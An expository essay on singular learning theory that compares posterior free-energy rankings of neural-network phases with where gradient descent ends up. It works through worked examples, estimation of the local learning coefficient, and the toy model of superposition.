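# Free-energy rankings of neural network solutions and where gradient descent ends up

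## The posterior, its phases and the single trained network

Sumio Watanabe and his students and collaborators developed singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. For a given amount of data, the theory ranks the kinds of solution a network can represent by how much posterior probability each has. A trained network, however, is a single parameter setting found by an optimiser, not by Bayesian inference. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) calls it a central open question whether the ranking also predicts where the optimiser ends up.

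The question matters because solutions can agree on every training example and disagree elsewhere. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) uses a small grid in which a simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese. If the cheese is in the top-left corner in every training episode, the rules "go to the cheese" and "go to the top-left corner" earn the same reward. In earlier experiments that Elliott and colleagues cite, training on such episodes produced mice that headed for the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. A Bayesian calculation on the same episodes would leave some probability on both rules, but the training run produced only one of them.

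*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) adapted one speech recognition model six times, changing only the random seed. On held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection within the training domain, the six word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection outside that domain, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed with the best LibriSpeech score had the worst Common Voice score. All six runs began from the same weights, so the differences could come only from the order of the data, the random masking of units during training, and some numerical noise from the hardware.

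### Weights, likelihood and posterior

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights and written w. The loss Lₙ(w) is the average penalty for the network's errors on the n training examples. In the Bayesian treatment, the network assigns a probability to each example, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability. Squared error equals this penalty, up to constants, if the noise in the data is assumed to be Gaussian. The probability of the whole training set under the weights w, called the likelihood, is therefore exp(−nLₙ(w)).

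The prior φ(w) is a probability distribution over weights that the statistician fixes before seeing any data. Multiplying it by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total is one, gives the posterior:

p(w | data) ∝ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w)

Since the weights vary continuously, any exact setting has probability zero, so only the probabilities of regions of weight space are useful to compare. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains that the probability that a random draw from the posterior belongs to a particular minimum of the loss is the integral of the posterior over the basin around that minimum. This integral is the basin's posterior mass. A wide region of mediocre weights can therefore have more mass than a narrow region of excellent ones.

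*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) divides weight space into regions, each built around its own best point, and "rather loosely" calls them phases. In practice, a phase is a region whose posterior mass concentrates around one kind of solution. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) calls these "internal models".

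Which phase holds most of the posterior mass can depend on the amount of data. Suppose phase A has an average loss of 0.50 and phase B has one of 0.49, but A has a thousand times as much prior probability. With n examples, the likelihood favours B by a factor of exp(0.01n). At 100 examples that factor is only 2.7, so A holds nearly all the mass. At 1,000 examples it is about 22,000, so B holds about 22 times as much mass as A. The two phases have equal mass at about 691 examples, which is the critical sample size. This example treats each phase's size as fixed, whereas in the theory's free energy formula the volume of good weights shrinks as n grows, at a rate set by the local learning coefficient, λ.

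### What a training run does

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) starts from one setting of the weights, usually random. It computes the direction in which the loss on a small random batch of training examples falls fastest, moves the weights a short way in that direction, and repeats with another batch. The learning rate scales the length of each step, and the batch size is the number of examples in each batch. SGD uses only the slope at the current weights and never adds up the volume of a region.

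A critical point of the loss is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero. At a local minimum, no small change to the weights lowers the loss. At a saddle, the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, so a training run can leave, but it may linger first because the gradient nearby is small. This delay appears as a plateau on a plot of loss against training steps.

Gradient descent without noise can also get permanently stuck in a poor local minimum. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) contrasts this with Bayesian sampling, where noise at any temperature above zero prevents permanent trapping. The paper reports agreement between its Bayesian theory and ordinary training, but this agreement depends on discarding the runs stuck at sub-optimal minima. Discarding them is reasonable for testing the theory's account of successful runs, but it also removes the cases where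 training and the posterior differ.

### Why neural networks are singular

A statistical model is regular if different weights always give different predictions and every small change to the weights changes the predictions to first order. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) states the second condition using the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the predicted probabilities are to small weight changes in each direction. The paper calls the model regular where this matrix is positive-definite and singular elsewhere. By a classical theorem, the posterior of a regular model approaches a bell-shaped distribution around the best-fitting weights as n grows, with a width determined by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix.

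Neural networks fail both conditions. In networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out leaves the network's function unchanged. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, finds this rescaling uninteresting because it is available almost everywhere in weight space. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, he tells Filan that the theory is interesting because of further freedoms that differ from one kind of solution to another. Solutions vary in how many directions the weights can move without changing the loss.

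The smallest useful example has two weights, a and b, and the function f(x) = abx. If every training label is zero, the loss is a²b², up to a constant factor. Levine also uses this function to introduce the subject. The loss is zero everywhere on the lines a = 0 and b = 0, so the perfect solutions form a cross of two flat valleys that meet at the origin. Along the line b = 0, the curvature of the valley walls is 2a², so the valley widens towards the origin, where every second derivative is zero.

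The usual shortcut, the Laplace approximation, fits a bell curve with matching curvature and divides by the determinant of the matrix of second derivatives. On the cross that determinant is zero and the bell curve would be infinitely wide. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, reject the method for neural networks on these grounds. Low-loss weights also cover a much larger area around the cross than in an ordinary bowl, a² + b². In the square where a and b both run from −1 to 1, which has area 4, weights with a loss below 0.0001 cover an area of about 0.22 around the cross and about 0.0003 in the bowl.

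The cross is simple enough that we can compare the posterior with gradient descent by direct calculation. We use a uniform prior on the square and scale the inputs so that the likelihood is exp(−na²b²). The central square where both weights are below 0.1 in absolute value has 1% of the prior mass, but about 18% of the posterior mass at n = 10,000 and about 42% at n = 1,000,000. As n grows, the posterior mass concentrates near the crossing, even though every point on the cross fits the data equally well.

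Gradient descent in very small steps instead leaves a² − b² unchanged, so a run that starts at (0.8, 0.3) moves to about (0.74, 0) and stops. A run reaches the crossing only if it starts exactly on a diagonal. If the starting weights come from the same uniform distribution as the prior, about 3.5% of runs end within 0.1 of the crossing, regardless of n. This mismatch with the posterior is harmless here because every point on the cross computes the same function. But it arises even though the landscape has no barriers or bad local minima, the most obvious obstacles.

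*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) states that the posterior concentrates on the most singular solutions, but that there is little reason in advance to expect SGD to favour them. It also notes growing empirical evidence that SGD does. The calculation on the cross leaves out the random noise of real training, so it cannot count against that evidence. It shows only that the preference does not follow from the shape of the loss alone.

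### Two meanings of "phase transition"

The literature uses "phase transition" for two different events. In a Bayesian transition, two phases of the posterior swap rank as the number of examples n grows, like the swap at 691 examples above. Chen and colleagues' definition ranks the phases by posterior mass at each n. Nothing moves from one phase to the other, because each n has its own posterior and the transition is found by comparing them.

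A dynamical transition happens within one training run. The weights are near one critical point, with a visible plateau in the loss, and later move near another without stopping at a third in between. The number of examples can stay the same while the number of training steps increases. A physicist would class a Bayesian transition with the boiling of water, where one state replaces another as the most favourable, whereas a dynamical transition is more like a ball rolling off one ledge onto the next.

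Murfet distinguishes two meanings of "learning process". In Bayesian statistics, it means the change in the relative probability of different parameters as data accumulate. In deep learning, it usually means training by SGD. One can guess that stages in the Bayesian process will also appear in training, and then check. But Murfet, who co-authored much of the work that relies on this guess, tells Filan that it "is not a theoretically justified step at this point".

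Elliott and colleagues relate training steps to the number of examples n in reinforcement learning, where each step uses fresh episodes. After S steps with B episodes each, B × S episodes have influenced the weights, and they use this product as n. They derive testable predictions from this correspondence, but write that the exact relation between the posterior and the distribution of SGD endpoints has not yet been formally described. The correspondence is hard to defend when SGD goes through a fixed training set many times, because the second pass brings no new examples.

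Chen and colleagues also state that neither kind of transition has to accompany the other. A Bayesian transition may have no matching dynamical transition if the two phases lie far apart in weight space or are separated by a high barrier, a rise in loss that every path between them must cross. Their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis conjectures that when a training run moves from one phase to another, there is also a Bayesian transition between the same two phases. If the hypothesis is true, the posterior helps to explain the transitions that occur in training, but training need not go through every Bayesian transition.

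### Two forms of the transfer question

"Does the posterior predict training?" can mean two things. The frequency question is whether a phase's share of posterior mass equals the share of training runs that end in it, when the runs differ in their starting weights and data order. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020) studies this question for functions instead of regions of weight space. For functions consistent with the training set, it compares the posterior probability of each function with the probability that SGD arrives at it. It finds a strong correlation, with smaller differences that depend on settings such as batch size and learning rate. A correlation across many functions doesn't show that the two probabilities are equal for any one of them.

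How well posterior mass predicts the phase of a given network is a separate question from whether it matches the fraction of runs that end in each phase. Suppose two phases hold 60% and 40% of the mass, and every run ends in the larger one. The masses don't match the frequencies, but predicting the phase with more mass is right every time. If exactly 60% of runs end in the larger phase instead, the masses match the frequencies, but the same prediction is wrong for 40% of networks.

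Information about the particular run can also make the posterior share redundant. On the cross, the starting value of a² − b² determines how far from the centre the run will end, so the share of mass near the crossing adds no further information. Large networks have no such simple conserved quantity, so the share may still be the best forecast before training begins, although after training the network itself can be examined directly.

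Murfet thinks that whether the posterior's ranking carries over to SGD depends on how close the competing solutions are in weight space. In Filan's interview he describes a training run that has reached a point where it can learn another feature of the data in two ways, one simpler and the other more accurate. The two solutions are then close together, and experiments can test whether SGD reaches the one the posterior favors. When solutions are far apart, the one a run reaches depends on its whole path from the start, which he expects to be very hard to describe in Bayesian terms.

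## How the free energy formula ranks phases

The ranking of phases in the posterior depends partly on how fast each phase shrinks as examples are added. With more examples, the likelihood falls faster as the loss rises, so a smaller set of weights around a phase's best point contributes to its mass. The local learning coefficient λ measures how fast this set shrinks.

### Volume and the local learning coefficient

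Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, start from a local minimum w* of the population loss L, which is the average loss over the source of the data instead of over one training set. Within a small ball around w*, they take all the weights whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than a tolerance ε. The volume V(ε) of this set shrinks as ε goes to zero:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

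Here log is the natural logarithm, c is a positive constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity, usually 1. If m = 1, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ. Lau and colleagues therefore interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the allowed error halves.

For the bowl w₁² + w₂², the weights with loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1. In a bowl with d weights, the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. Making the bowl steeper changes the coefficient c but not the exponent, so λ is the same at every minimum of a regular model.

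The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is degenerate. On the square where both weights run from −1 to 1, it is below ε when |w₁| is below √ε/w₂². Integrating over w₂ gives an area of 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε. The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4. The table also includes the cross a²b² from the previous section, which has m = 2 because its area formula contains a logarithm.

| Loss | Area with loss below ε | Area at ε = 0.0001 | λ | m |
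|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 0.0003 | 1 | 1 |
| a²b² | 4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)) | 0.22 | 1/2 | 2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε | 0.76 | 1/4 | 1 |

When the loss is a product of even powers, each factor w^(2k) contributes 1/(2k). λ is the smallest of these numbers, and m is the number of factors that attain it. Other losses need a change of coordinates first. For example, the bowl becomes r² in polar coordinates, and the area element brings an extra factor of r, which raises the contribution from 1/2 to 2/2 = 1. Heisuke Hironaka proved that suitable coordinates exist whenever the loss is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point. Levine notes that finding them by hand is feasible only for small models.

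*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) derives λ for networks with one hidden layer of units that square their input. With ten inputs and five outputs, each hidden unit has 15 weights. Changing the weights along one direction leaves the output unchanged, because these units can be rescaled like ReLU units. Each unit therefore adds 14/2 = 7 to λ, up to a ceiling of 137.5, which the network reaches at 20 units. A network with 100 units has 1,500 weights but still has λ = 137.5, while a regular model of that size would have λ = 750. The formula assumes a generic solution, and solutions with special structure can have a lower λ.

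A smooth, invertible change of coordinates stretches volumes by a bounded factor, so it changes c but not λ. Lau and colleagues prove this and point out that the result covers the rescaling of ReLU units, which undermines measures of flatness based on second derivatives.

A solution can have a low λ even when its function is complicated in the everyday sense. In response to a criticism by Joar Skalse, Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight w between 0 and 1, f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. If f₁ is the true function, the loss near w = 1 is quadratic and λ = 1/2. If f₂ is the true function, the loss near w = 0 is proportional to w¹⁶ and λ = 1/16, so the lookup table is simpler by this measure. Lau and colleagues call the example contrived and suspect that low λ and simple functions go together more often in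 real networks, but they offer this as a direction for research.

### From volume to free energy

The marginal likelihood, Zₙ, is the integral of exp(−nLₙ(w))φ(w) over all weights. If phases A, B and so on divide up weight space, Zₙ is the sum of the integrals over each phase. The posterior mass of A is its integral, Zₙ(A), divided by Zₙ, and its local free energy is Fₙ(A) = −log Zₙ(A). Zₙ cancels in the ratio of A's mass to B's, which is therefore exp(Fₙ(B) − Fₙ(A)).

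The volume formula gives a quick estimate of Zₙ(A). Let L_A be the lowest loss in the phase. Weights with loss L_A + t contribute in proportion to exp(−nL_A) exp(−nt). The second factor is near one when t is far below 1/n and near zero when t is far above it. So the integral is roughly exp(−nL_A) times the prior volume of the weights within 1/n of the best loss. Setting ε = 1/n in the volume formula and taking minus the logarithm gives

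Fₙ(A) ≈ nL_A + λ_A log n − (m_A − 1) log log n + constant

Watanabe proved the rigorous version, in which the training loss at the best weights replaces L_A and the remainder stays bounded in probability as n grows. In a regular model the second term is (d/2) log n, the penalty that the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for comparing statistical models, charges for d parameters. Chen and colleagues apply the expansion to each phase separately and absorb everything after the second term into a number c_A, which they treat as constant:

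Fₙ(A) ≈ nL_A + λ_A log n + c_A

The omitted log log n term explains the slow concentration on the cross. Points on the arms away from the centre have λ = 1/2 and m = 1, and the crossing has the same λ but m = 2. The crossing's advantage therefore grows only like log n, so a hundredfold increase in n raised the central square's share only from 18% to 42%.

### When two phases swap rank

Let phase B have the lower loss, and write ΔL = L_B − L_A, Δλ = λ_B − λ_A and Δc = c_B − c_A. The two free energies are equal when

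nΔL + Δλ log n + Δc = 0

A has more mass as long as the left side is positive. Usually the phase with lower loss, B, is also more complex, so ΔL is negative and Δλ is positive. B's advantage in loss grows in proportion to n, while its complexity penalty grows only with log n, so B eventually overtakes A.

If Δc = 0, the condition becomes n/log n = −Δλ/ΔL. Chen and colleagues observe that n/log n increases for n above 3, so there is at most one crossing in that range, and that a crossing requires Δλ to be positive. The ratio −Δλ/ΔL also has to exceed about 2.7, the smallest value of n/log n for n above 1. If it is below that value, B has more mass at every sample size. If Δc is not zero, the left side of the original condition peaks at n = −Δλ/ΔL, and A has more mass over some range of n only if the peak is above zero.

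If B is both more accurate and simpler, A can lead at first only if Δc is large and positive, which in practice means A has a larger share of the prior. The same is true if B is more accurate and the two phases are equally complex, as in the earlier example with a critical sample size of 691. There, A's lead came entirely from having a thousand times B's share of the prior, which gives a Δc of log 1,000, or about 6.9. If ΔL, Δλ and Δc are all negative, B leads at every sample size.

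If ΔL = −0.02, Δλ = 3 and Δc = 0, the two phases have equal mass when n/log n = 150, which gives a critical sample size of about 1,042. At n = 500, the left side of the condition is −10 + 18.6 = 8.6, so the simpler phase A has about exp(8.6), or 5,700, times as much mass as B. At n = 2,000, it is −40 + 22.8 = −17.2, and B has about 3 × 10⁷ times as much mass as A. The odds shift from ten to one in favor of A at about 905 examples to ten to one in favor of B at about 1,175. Outside that range, one phase has more than 90% of their combined mass, which is why researchers call the change a phase transition rather than a gradual shift.

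A phase of intermediate complexity may never have the lowest free energy. Suppose three phases have losses of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05 and λ values of 2, 5 and 6, with equal constants. The third overtakes the second at about 170 examples, while the first still ranks above both. The third then overtakes the first at about 500, so the second never ranks first. Chen and colleagues derive the general rule that, in a sequence of transitions with equal constants, each transition must reduce the loss by less per unit of added λ than the one before.

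The constants are the least certain part of the calculation. Chen and colleagues write that these constants are not well understood, and assume that the prior makes the leading contribution to them. For a standard normal prior, this contribution is half the squared length of the best weight vector. If the best weights of A and B have squared lengths 4 and 10, Δc is 3, and the critical sample size in the example rises from 1,042 to about 1,215. Halving the width of the prior raises Δc to 12 and the critical size to about 1,717. Elliott and colleagues note that changing the prior can delay a transition or remove it.

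Random variation between training sets has an effect of similar size. Chen and colleagues often compare phases using the population loss instead of the training loss, but the difference in total training loss between two phases varies between training sets by an amount proportional to √n. If the difference per example has a standard deviation of 0.1, the total varies by about 3.2 at n = 1,042, slightly more than the effect of Δc = 3. The formula's critical sample size is therefore an estimate of where the swap typically happens, and the swap for a single training set can happen hundreds of examples earlier or later.

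### Phases with equal loss

Two solutions that make the same predictions on every input the data source produces have the same loss at every n. For example, the rules "go to the cheese" and "go to the top-left corner" make the same predictions if the cheese is always in that corner. With ΔL = 0, the linear term drops out, and the odds in favour of the simpler phase (the one with lower λ) are n^Δλ exp(Δc), where Δλ and Δc are the other phase's λ and constant minus those of the simpler one. More examples of the same kind only increase these odds.

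When two phases have equal loss, more data strengthens the posterior's preference for the simpler one slowly. If their λ values differ by 0.5 and their constants are equal, the odds in favour of the simpler phase are 100 to 1 at 10,000 examples and 1,000 to 1 at a million. By comparison, a loss gap of only 0.001 gives odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the lower-loss phase at 10,000 examples. According to *Patterning* (2026), λ determines which algorithm the posterior favours among alternatives of equal loss, but that holds in the limit of large n. With the same λ difference of 0.5, a simpler phase with a hundredth of the other's prior volume would have only even odds at 10,000 examples. Under a standard normal prior, a difference of 9.2 in the squared length of the best weights produces a disadvantage of this size.

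A few examples that separate the two solutions are enough to overturn a lead of this kind. Suppose one example in a thousand separates them, and the simpler solution's log-likelihood is 2 units lower on each. The average loss gap is then 0.002, and with Δλ = 0.5 the phases swap at about 1,890 examples, when the training set contains on average only about two separating examples. Each shifts the odds by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4, so two shift them by about 55, which outweighs the factor of 43 from the difference in λ.

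Cullen and colleagues apply the equal-loss comparison to grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and begins to generalise only much later. They compare a memorising solution with a generalising one, both with nearly zero training loss on a fixed data set. The generalising solution has the lower λ, so they conclude that it has more posterior mass. They treat when training moves from one to the other as a separate question about the optimiser. Their case differs from the corner and cheese example because a memorising solution fails on fresh data from the same source. With more examples, its loss would rise, and the linear term would decide the ranking regardless of λ.

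The comparison does not account for what the designer wanted. Levine points out that the solution with the lowest λ can be a shortcut that imitates the intended behaviour on the training distribution but fails elsewhere.

### Conditions on the formula

Watanabe's theorem describes the limit of large n, but a critical sample size is finite. Chen and colleagues call this a fundamental tension and say theory alone may not be able to settle whether the formula holds in a given range of n. They check the formula by sampling the posterior of one small network. Agreement supports the formula for that network at those sample sizes, but other networks need separate checks.

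*From Global to Local* (2025) also lists technical conditions for the theorem. These include that the prior must cover a bounded region, the log-likelihood must be analytic in the weights, and all the best weights must give the same predicted distribution. ReLU networks can violate the analyticity condition because ReLU units have a kink at zero. Lau and colleagues stress that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that one can often relax them case by case.

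The requirement on predictions is part of a condition called relatively finite variance, under which weights whose loss is close to the best must also make nearly the same predictions as the best weights on each example. Without it, two points in one phase could have equal population loss and still differ in total training loss by an amount of order √n, which would outweigh the λ log n term. The condition holds if some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data.

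Elliott and colleagues prove a version of the formula for reinforcement learning. They show that the condition follows from their other assumption at a global minimum but has to be verified at any other local minimum. In a transition driven by a loss gap, the best point of at least one phase is not a global minimum. The formula is therefore better justified for two solutions that both fit the data perfectly than for the transitions that motivate most of the experiments.

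Chen and colleagues also assume that each phase has an interior point that minimises the loss within the phase. A region around a saddle has no such point. If the loss near the saddle is a² − b², every setting with |b| greater than |a| has a lower loss than the saddle. These settings fill half of any disc around the saddle, so V(ε) does not shrink to zero with ε and λ is undefined. The posterior mass concentrates at the edge of the region. If the region extends to b = 0.1, the likelihood at that edge is exp(100) times its value at the saddle when n = 10,000, and moving the edge changes the free energy.

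This is a drawback because training often lingers near saddles. Levine lists finding the right quantity for saddles as an open problem, and suggests measuring the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. For a² − b² this volume is proportional to ε log(1/ε), so the exponent would be 1 and the multiplicity 2. It is unknown whether such an exponent ranks plateaus the way λ ranks minima.

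### Estimating λ by sampling

For most networks nobody can compute λ exactly, so researchers estimate it from how much the loss rises when the weights move randomly around w*. Lau and colleagues use a tempered posterior in which a factor β = 1/log n multiplies the log-likelihood, so that 10,000 examples count as about 1,086. They add a penalty (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² that keeps the samples near w*. The estimate is

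λ̂ = nβ × (average of Lₙ(w) over the samples − Lₙ(w*))

For the bowl w₁² + w₂² without the penalty, the average loss of the samples is 1/(nβ), and the estimate is exactly 1.

The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts at w*. Each step moves a short way down the gradient of the tempered loss on a random batch, moves slightly back towards w*, and adds Gaussian noise with a variance equal to the step size. Each sample takes about as much computation as one SGD step, which makes the method usable on large networks.

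*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) sets the strength γ of the pull so that the samples cover the volume of the minimum without reaching neighbouring minima. On the bowl with 10,000 examples, γ = 100 lowers the estimate from 1 to 0.96, and γ = 1,000 lowers it to 0.68. Lau and colleagues show that their sampling average matches the free energy of the posterior with the penalty included. They conjecture that the coefficient in this free energy equals λ, and leave the exact conditions on γ to future work.

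Even perfect sampling can miss λ, because the estimate depends on the volume of weights at a finite tolerance. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) distinguishes the limiting value from what a sampler measures at finite temperature, and notes that the two converge only logarithmically when the multiplicity is 2. For the cross, where the true value is 0.5, exact sampling over the whole square would give an estimate of about 0.39 at 10,000 examples and 0.42 at a million. Such errors matter most between phases with equal loss, where a difference of 0.1 in λ changes the predicted odds at 10,000 examples by a factor of 2.5.

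The best evidence for the estimator comes from deep linear networks, which have no nonlinearity between layers. Their true λ is known from theory, and Lau and colleagues report accurate estimates in networks with up to 100 million weights. No true value is available for the image classifier ResNet18, so they compare only the relative sizes of estimates from similar training runs.

Some sampler settings can produce negative estimates of λ, although λ is positive by definition. Chen and colleagues ran 500 SGLD steps with a fixed step size of 0.001 at points along their training runs, and got negative values at the most degenerate ones. Since they computed the loss on the full training set, a negative estimate means that the samples had a lower average loss than the starting weights, so those weights did not minimise the loss over the region the sampler visited. Chen and colleagues report that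 adapting the step size to the degeneracy of the point corrects this, and that the uncorrected estimates still put the points in the right order. That order shows which of two phases is simpler, but applying the crossing condition also requires the size of the difference in λ.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures the local volume instead of the exponent λ. The paper criticises the pull towards w* as ad hoc and says that its method needs few samples, while SGLD needs many passes through the data to settle. A volume at a fixed tolerance also includes the constant c, which λ leaves out and which can determine how phases of equal loss rank. But the volume depends on the choice of coordinates, as Lau and colleagues point out. Changing coordinates leaves posterior mass unchanged because the prior density changes with them, so a volume can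 stand in for posterior mass only if the volume is measured under the prior.

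## Posterior transitions in the toy model of superposition

Chen and colleagues tested the free energy ranking on a network with only 18 weights. At that size they could calculate λ exactly for the most important phases, so the test avoids errors from estimating λ. They could also sample the whole posterior and measure how much of it lay in each phase.

### The network and its task

The network comes from earlier work on superposition, the storage of more features than a network has dimensions. It is an autoencoder, which means that its output should reproduce its input. The input x is a list of six numbers, called features. In each example only one feature is non-zero. Every feature is equally likely to be the active one, and its strength μ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The output is

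f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here W is a matrix with two rows and six columns, and b is a list of six numbers called biases. Multiplying by W compresses the six features into two numbers, and multiplying by Wᵀ expands these back into six. Each column of W represents one feature as an arrow in the plane.

If feature i is active with strength μ, output j is ReLU(μWᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ). The dot product Wᵢ·Wⱼ is positive if the two arrows are less than 90 degrees apart, zero at 90 degrees and negative beyond that. A perfect network would give μ at output i and zero at the other five. The loss is the squared error, summed over the six outputs and averaged over inputs.

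### What the polygons represent

Many critical points of this loss are regular polygons, with the tips of the non-zero arrows at the corners. In the 4-gon, four arrows have length 1 and zero bias. Neighbouring arrows are perpendicular, so their dot product is zero, and opposite arrows have a negative dot product, which the ReLU turns into zero. The network therefore reproduces these four features perfectly. The other two features have arrows of length zero, and the network outputs zero when they are active. The squared error on those inputs averages 1/3, the mean of μ², and they make up a third of all inputs, so the loss is 1/9, or about 0.111.

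The 5-gon stores a fifth feature but introduces some interference. Its arrows are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature also raises the outputs of its two neighbours. A bias of −0.282 cancels most of this increase, and the arrows have a length of 1.17 to compensate for the bias. Features with a strength below about 0.21 produce no output. The average error is about 0.016 for each of the five stored features and 1/3 for the sixth.

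In the 6-gon, the arrows are only 60 degrees apart, and the interference is worse. The bias is −0.618, each arrow has length 1.32, and the network outputs zero for features weaker than about 0.35. The average error is 0.048 for every feature, about three times the 5-gon's error on the features it stores. The 6-gon still has the lower total loss because it stores every feature.

A plus sign marks a positive bias on a feature with no arrow. In the 5⁺-gon, the sixth output has a bias of 1/12, so the network always outputs 1/12 for the missing feature, whether or not that feature is active. This is the feature's average value, since it is active in one example out of six with an average strength of 1/2. This constant output lowers the loss by 1/144, or about 0.007.

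A minus sign marks a large negative bias on one of the 4-gon's own corners. The network's output for that corner's feature is always zero, so the 4⁻-gon stores only three features. With four minus signs, the network outputs zero for every input and the loss is 1/3. Small changes to the weights then have no effect on the loss, so λ = 0. Chen and colleagues list 18 families of critical points for six features, 15 of them variants of the 4-gon, but do not claim the list is complete.

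The test of the Bayesian theory mainly concerns three of these families. The last row gives half the squared length of the weights, which is the prior's contribution to the constant c. For the 5-gon this value is a lower bound, because the spare bias can take any negative value.

| Quantity | 5-gon | 5⁺-gon | 6-gon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss L | 0.06874 | 0.06180 | 0.04819 |
| λ | 7 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
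| Prior's contribution to c | 3.62417 | 3.62764 | 6.37767 |

### Counting free directions

Near each of these three critical points, the loss rises quadratically in some directions and stays constant in the rest. Each direction in which it rises contributes 1/2 to λ, as in a bowl, so the λ values in the table are half the number of these directions.

The network has 12 entries in W and 6 biases, so its parameter space has 18 directions. Rotating the polygon doesn't change the dot products, so the loss stays constant. At the 6-gon, this is the only direction along which the loss is constant. The other 17 give λ = 17/2 = 8.5.

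The 5-gon has three more free directions than the 6-gon. Its sixth bias is negative, so small changes to that bias or to the two coordinates of the sixth arrow leave the sixth output at zero. A short sixth arrow also can't push the other outputs above zero, because their biases are negative too. The loss rises in the remaining 14 directions, so λ = 7. Moving from the 5-gon to the 6-gon removes the three free directions and raises λ by 3/2.

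The 5⁺-gon stores no more features than the 5-gon, but it has the same λ as the 6-gon. Its positive bias keeps the sixth output active, so changing the bias or the sixth arrow changes the loss. The constant guess of 1/12 therefore adds as much complexity as storing the sixth feature.

### The predicted critical sample size

For the swap from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, the table gives

ΔL = 0.04819 − 0.06874 = −0.02055

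Δλ = 8.5 − 7 = 1.5

Δc = 6.37767 − 3.62417 = 2.7535

The crossing condition from the previous section becomes −0.02055n + 1.5 log n + 2.7535 = 0, which gives n ≈ 601. The predicted odds are about 6 to 1 in favour of the 5-gon at n = 500 and about 6 to 1 in favour of the 6-gon at n = 700.

The 5⁺-gon should never hold the most posterior mass. It has the same λ as the 6-gon and a higher loss, so only its smaller weights can give it an advantage over the 6-gon. The formula predicts that this advantage disappears at about 202 examples. The 5⁺-gon would overtake the 5-gon only at about 1,590 examples, long after the 6-gon has overtaken both.

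The prior has a large effect on the predicted critical sample size, which would be about 445 instead of 601 if Δc were 0. The difference comes from the 6-gon's longer arrows and larger biases.

Knowing λ exactly matters even more. Chen and colleagues also estimated λ by SGLD, tuning the step sizes by hand and discarding chains that fell to a lower loss. They obtained 7.7 for the 5-gon, 9.9 for the 5⁺-gon and 9.0 for the 6-gon. The 5-gon and 6-gon estimates give a Δλ of about 1.3 and a critical sample size of about 539. But the standard deviations across chains were 0.85 for the 5-gon and 0.59 for the 6-gon. Moving Δλ by one combined standard deviation in either direction puts the critical sample size anywhere from about 210 to about 915 examples. In a network where λ can only be estimated this precisely, the same formula would be of little use for predicting when the swap happens.

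### Sampling the posterior

Chen and colleagues estimated the actual posterior masses with the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a Markov chain method that uses the gradient to follow long paths through weight space and ends each path when it begins to turn back. If the chains run long enough, the fraction of samples in a phase approaches its posterior mass. Unlike the SGLD chains used to estimate λ, these chains have to move freely between phases.

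Each sample size had ten training sets, with six chains run on each from random starting points. Each chain ran for 5,500 steps, and the first 500 were discarded. Keeping every tenth step of the remaining 5,000 gave 3,000 samples per training set. The prior on all 18 weights was standard normal.

They sorted the samples automatically by how many arrow tips were at the corners of the convex hull (the smallest convex shape that contains all six tips) and how many biases were positive. A sample with five corners and one positive bias, for example, went into the 5⁺ phase. They then averaged each phase's share of the samples over the ten training sets.

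The 5-gon and the 6-gon swapped rank between n = 600 and n = 700, close to the predicted 601. The 5⁺-gon was present around the swap, but with much less posterior mass than either, as predicted.

Smaller versions of the network gave two further checks. With four features, the 4-gon has zero loss and should hold the most posterior mass at every sample size, and it did. With five features, the posterior moved from the 4-gon to the 5-gon, and the 4⁺-gon never led, although it has a lower loss than the 4-gon. These results support the ranking but are a weaker test of when the swap happens, because the second derivatives of the loss at the 4-gon depend on the direction of approach, and the calculation therefore gives λ values from 4 to 5.5. With five features, the predicted swap could be anywhere between about 186 and 383 examples.

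### Errors in the sorting

A sample can have five corners without being close to a 5-gon. If many samples were like this, the shares would not measure the phases that the formula describes. To check this, Chen and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps that place similar samples close together, ignoring rotations and relabelled features. They inspected samples from the clusters at n = 500, 700 and 1,000. The largest clusters were real 5-gons or 6-gons, and the inspection confirmed the swap between n = 600 and n = 700.

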